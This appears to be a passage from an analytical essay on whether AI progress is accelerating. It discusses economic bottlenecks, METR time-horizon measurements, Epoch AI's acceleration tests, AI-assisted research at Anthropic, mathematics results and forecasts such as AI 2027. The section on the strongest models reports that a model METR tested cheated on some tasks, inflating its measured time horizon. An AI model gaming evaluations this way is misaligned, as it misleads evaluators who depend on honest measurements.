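| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

An elasticity of 1 therefore removes the obstacle that worries Jones and Tonetti. With an elasticity of 0.3, even unlimited output from 95% of tasks would multiply total output by only about 3.6.

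Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation leads to new ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere start improving as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and incomes become infinite by about 2060. But if some essential tasks always need people, incomes stay finite and growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

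The historical evidence behind the simulation is weaker than the theory. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to estimate how many tasks industry had automated each year. They found that machines' productivity had risen at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. When they halved ChatGPT's estimates, this minimum fell to 0.1 points.

Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks matter but show that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. Growth also becomes explosive in Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation. The two groups therefore disagree less about the mechanism than about how fast AI will take over the remaining tasks and whether it will ever do all of them.

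Weak links limit the revenue loop because they limit how much customers gain from AI, and AI companies can't earn more than that. But the loop may be far from this limit. If the 19% gain in the table applied to the whole world, it would be worth about $21 trillion a year, nearly 30 times what the four largest spenders plan to invest in 2026.

### What could break the loop

Chips are useless until a data centre has room and electricity for them. If computing power keeps growing 3.3-fold a year and chips do 40% more work per unit of electricity each year, AI's demand for electricity still has to grow about 2.3-fold a year, and power stations and transmission lines take years to build. Late construction has already had a small effect, as Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity. Voters may be another obstacle.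 Khaleej Times reports that scepticism about data centres arguably contributed to the Democrats' large victory in the American midterm elections.

If planned data centres were cancelled, AI capability would keep rising, but more slowly, because chips already in use would keep working. The financial damage could spread further, because AI companies have promised to pay for computing many years ahead. Anthropic's commitments come to about $895 billion, roughly 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. They extend to 2045 and, if spread evenly, would be about $47 billion a year, not much more than the company now spends on computing. Anthropic could afford this if its revenue stayed level, but if its revenue halved it would still owe the money, and suppliers that had borrowed to build its data centres could also be in financial trouble.

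Even if nothing goes wrong, spending can't keep growing at this rate. *679 Milliarden Dollar für die KI*, an article on a German investment site, reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta invested about $40 billion in 2017. It also cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that the large cloud and platform companies will invest $1.6 trillion in 2027. If the four companies' spending kept growing by 84% a year, it would reach a tenth of today's world output in less than five years and all of it in just over eight.

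Unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster, growth in AI investment will have to slow to roughly the economy's growth rate. Chips would still get better. If spending grew by 3% a year and each dollar bought 40% more computing power every year, purchases of computing power would double about every 23 months. The total stock of computing power would eventually grow at the same pace, instead of doubling every seven months as it has since 2022.

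## Whether AI progress as a whole has sped up

Strong feedback through research or revenue should eventually make AI capability grow faster. Several measures show faster growth in recent years. But a new training method or a sharper rise in spending can also speed up progress, and some of the apparent acceleration may come from the tests themselves.

### The time horizon

METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, on average, across six years of models. After expanding its set of tasks in January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196.5 days over the whole period and at 130.8 days, a little over four months, from 2023 on. The horizon grows about 3.6-fold a year at the slower pace and about sevenfold at the faster one.

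Part of the change came from the new tasks. On the old tasks, the doubling time from 2023 on was 165.3 days, with a confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, which barely includes the new figure.

Even so, the pace is better established than the horizons themselves. METR often had only a few people's times for a task, and sometimes only an estimate. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated how this uncertainty affects the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, whereas a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that doubles every task's time, for example, doubles every horizon but leaves the doubling time the same.

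METR may have given its hardest tasks to its most skilled testers, who would have finished them faster than the other testers. If so, the horizon has grown faster than the graph shows.

The strongest models are the hardest to measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks took people that long. In June, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. The lowest and highest are about four and a half doublings apart, or more than a year and a half of progress at the recent pace.

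Models were weaker on the judgement tasks in METR's November update, according to Newsroom America. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

AI agents also appear less capable in AI companies' own records than on the benchmark. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their horizon on this work was therefore still under four hours, far below the sixteen hours that METR had measured for Claude Mythos in the spring. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data contradict forecasts based on METR's graph. He adds that the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied.

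Naam is right about the level, but the evidence on growth is mixed. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded 35% of the time on tasks of four to eight hours, a higher rate than they had managed in March on tasks half as long. So at this lower level of reliability, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months. Part of the gain may have come from staff learning which tasks to give them.

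### Epoch AI's test for a change of pace

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested for acceleration on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line. Another used two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and a third was a line that could bend once. Four more steepened gradually, at different speeds. The last was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date.

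A curve with more adjustable parts usually fits past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted data they had not been fitted to. It fitted each curve to the early models, checked the curve's predictions for the following six months, then added the next model and repeated this. This is a harder test than the one Ge and colleagues used for their logistic curve.

The two separate lines predicted best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. The change came in 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Several of the steepening curves predicted nearly as well, so the data do not determine a precise growth rate or show whether the pace rose once or has been rising ever since.

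WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. Models taking the test get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and companies have not concentrated on training for such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

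### One series on three scales

Whether progress is accelerating depends on the scale used to measure it. The table follows an imaginary series of models that gain five points per period on a capability index. Each gain doubles the time horizon, and the benchmark score follows the same kind of S-shaped curve that the ECI assumes.

| Period | Capability index | Time horizon | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
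| 0 | 100 | 15 minutes | 5% |
| 1 | 105 | 30 minutes | 12% |
| 2 | 110 | 1 hour | 27% |
| 3 | 115 | 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 | 120 | 4 hours | 73% |
| 5 | 125 | 8 hours | 88% |
| 6 | 130 | 16 hours | 95% |

All three columns describe the same models, but they show different trends. Progress looks steady on the index. The horizon grows exponentially, and more than half of its total rise comes in the last period. The benchmark score seems to speed up until about period 3 and then slow down, because it cannot go above 100%.

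METR's results follow much the same pattern as this table. Its estimate of a model's horizon doubles with about every extra 6% of the tasks the model completes, so exponential growth in hours is close to linear growth in tasks completed. If hours were the natural unit of ability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5, at about five hours, to Claude Opus 4.6, at about twelve, would be a greater advance than all earlier progress in AI, which hardly anyone believes.

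Nobody has found a unit for AI capability that always represents the same amount, as a degree does for temperature. Intelligence tests have the same problem. An IQ of 130 is higher than one of 115, but nobody can independently check that the gap equals the one between 100 and 115. Stretching some parts of a scale and squeezing others can turn any rising curve into a straight line.

The bend in 2024 still needs an explanation, since it appears on scales that people chose before they knew the result. The tests themselves could have caused it. Suppose a year of steady progress raises scores by 5 percentage points while models are on the easy half of a test, and by 10 points once they reach the hard half, where small differences in ability affect the score more. The pace would seem to double when models reached the hard half.

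A similar distortion may have affected both main measures. METR's shortest tasks are single steps in programming, while its longer ones need many steps in a row, so a slightly more reliable model does much better on them. From 2024 on, the ECI added many new tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning, which separate models more sharply than the older tests did. If both measures are distorted in the same way, their agreement is weaker evidence of acceleration than it seems. WeirdML showed no bend, and because it is a single test, it would not have had this problem.

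Comparing developers avoids much of the difficulty. If one company takes six months to get from one level to another and its rival takes a year, the first company is faster on any scale.

### What each cause would leave behind

Steady growth in staff or computing power, however fast, produces a steady trend. The trend steepens only if an input starts growing faster or something new is added. The table lists the main possible causes of a steeper trend.

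| Cause | When progress should speed up | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | From late 2024 | Similar at all leading companies; strongest on tasks a computer can check |
| Faster growth in computing power | As training runs or experiments grow faster | Little or no change in progress per unit of computing power |
| Faster growth in staff | Some time after hiring speeds up | No rise in progress per researcher |
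| Training aimed at the tests | As companies adopt a test as a target | Smaller gains on new or private tests |
| AI-assisted research | After researchers adopt capable agents | Strongest where the best internal models are; persists after allowing for staff and computing power |

AI assistance is a poor explanation for the bend in 2024. Claude Code did not come out until February 2025, and developers in METR's first trial, which began that month, worked more slowly with AI. The arrival of reasoning models fits the date much better.

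Using reinforcement learning to train models to reason can also produce fast growth for a limited time. If reinforcement learning takes up 1% of a company's training budget, the company can spend ten times as much on it and raise the whole budget by only 9%. Once it takes up half, another tenfold increase would make the whole budget five and a half times as large. Some of the rapid progress since 2024 may have come from this cheap early expansion, in which case progress would slow as the expansion ended.

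The best evidence that AI-assisted research has sped up progress comes from METR's assessment at Anthropic in autumn 2026. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The earlier period began in March 2024, so it already included the first year of reasoning models. In findings that Mowshowitz quotes, METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change.

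The interval understates the uncertainty about the size of the change. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. If Anthropic's internal models were helping it more than other companies' models were helping them, one would expect a larger gain at Anthropic. But METR also offered more mundane explanations, such as that Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low.

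The shape of the trend is also open to dispute. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone can be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change of pace, although he was always sceptical of that explanation. METR's estimate also includes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026, and a single jump no longer fits once these are included. The forum user dprkay redrew the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one matched the data quite well. Training a larger model could explain the jump more easily than the steeper trend after it.

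METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80% of the extra 0.9, AI now accounts for about 38% of the current pace, plus whatever it was contributing before. That would refute the claim that AI contributes nothing to its own progress. But the 80% is a judgement, and outsiders can do little to check it because of Anthropic's redactions. One sceptic of an intelligence explosion, quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), complained that the report "is missing too much".

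Even a well-measured doubling of the pace would not show that the acceleration can sustain itself. METR's new trend covers a handful of models over one year, and Anthropic's computing power grew rapidly during that year.

### Mathematics as a test case

Progress has been most dramatic in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the earlier record for a single year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous of these problems.

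The number of problems AI solves can rise sharply even when its ability rises steadily. Suppose the difficulty of 100 problems follows a bell curve, with most of them near the middle. As a model's ability climbs in equal steps from far below the average difficulty to the average, the number it can solve goes from 0 to 2, then 16, then 50, because more of the problems lie near the average. Mathematicians had also left unsolved only the problems that were too hard for them, so AI would have solved almost none of these until it passed the best mathematicians, and many soon afterwards.

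The amount of effort also increased. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to its agents, which solved at least 372 of them within weeks, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Each solution took, on average, as much computing power as about three hours of reasoning with OpenAI's public models. No group of mathematicians could have worked through 4,000 hard problems in that time, so part of the increase comes from attempting so many problems.

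The count shows that AI can make extremely fast progress on problems with checkable answers. It doesn't help much to tell the possible causes apart, because reasoning models, more computing power and AI-assisted research would all have raised the count.

People also disagree about what success in mathematics implies for AI research. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects the methods behind the proof to work on anything that can definitely be tested, including making AI better at making AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* says the proof may foreshadow faster progress in AI, since improving models takes similar mathematical work, but that such ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding.

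Yudkowsky's argument is strong for the parts of AI research that can be scored quickly and reliably, such as making training code faster. It is weaker for deciding what is worth testing, as the failure of METR's request for useful new tests suggests. Performance on real work can also lag behind benchmark scores. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

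### Forecasts of further acceleration

In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* presented a pilot study of how likely AI experts and superforecasters thought AI progress was to become three times as fast by 2029. The experts put the chance at 20%, and the superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting contests, put it at 8%. Fifteen months later, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had already doubled in speed and said it would not be surprised by a tripling. One company's results do not settle the question for the whole field, but both groups' forecasts now look low.

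Forecasters were also slow to anticipate the results in mathematics. In the post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky noted that a week before Alpöge's announcement, they still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis around 2035.

Jack Clark forecasts a 60% chance that AI will build its own successor by the end of 2028. His forecast is about autonomy, so it could come true even if AI progress doesn't speed up.

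The best-known detailed forecast of acceleration is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. *AI 2027* describes AI's help with a research multiplier, the number of months a company would need without AI to make the algorithmic progress it makes in one month with AI. The multiplier leaves out growth in computing power. If algorithms and computing power each account for half of progress, the multiplier must reach 3 to double the overall pace. Mowshowitz considers METR's finding at Anthropic to be several months ahead of the scenario.

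The blogger titotal published a long critique of the forecasting model behind the scenario in 2025. In one version of the model, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes four months, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, whether the horizon starts at a minute or at a day. The assumed shape of the curve therefore largely determined the forecast dates, and titotal argued that the curve fitted METR's past data badly. This is a serious objection to the model's dates, but it does not show that the horizon will grow more slowly.

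The authors revised the model and moved their expected dates several years later. In November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic, they moved the dates earlier again. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, wrote that it seemed "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thinks some people are overreacting to the report.

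These forecasts vary so widely because small differences in the assumed acceleration change the date a lot. Suppose that fully automating AI research takes as much further progress as Anthropic would have made in ten years at its pace before October 2025. At 1.4 times that pace, it takes about seven years, and at 1.9 times, a little over five. If the pace starts at 1.9 times the old one and doubles every year, it takes just over two years. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would rule out further acceleration in the following twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation, and it was not confident in its final view.
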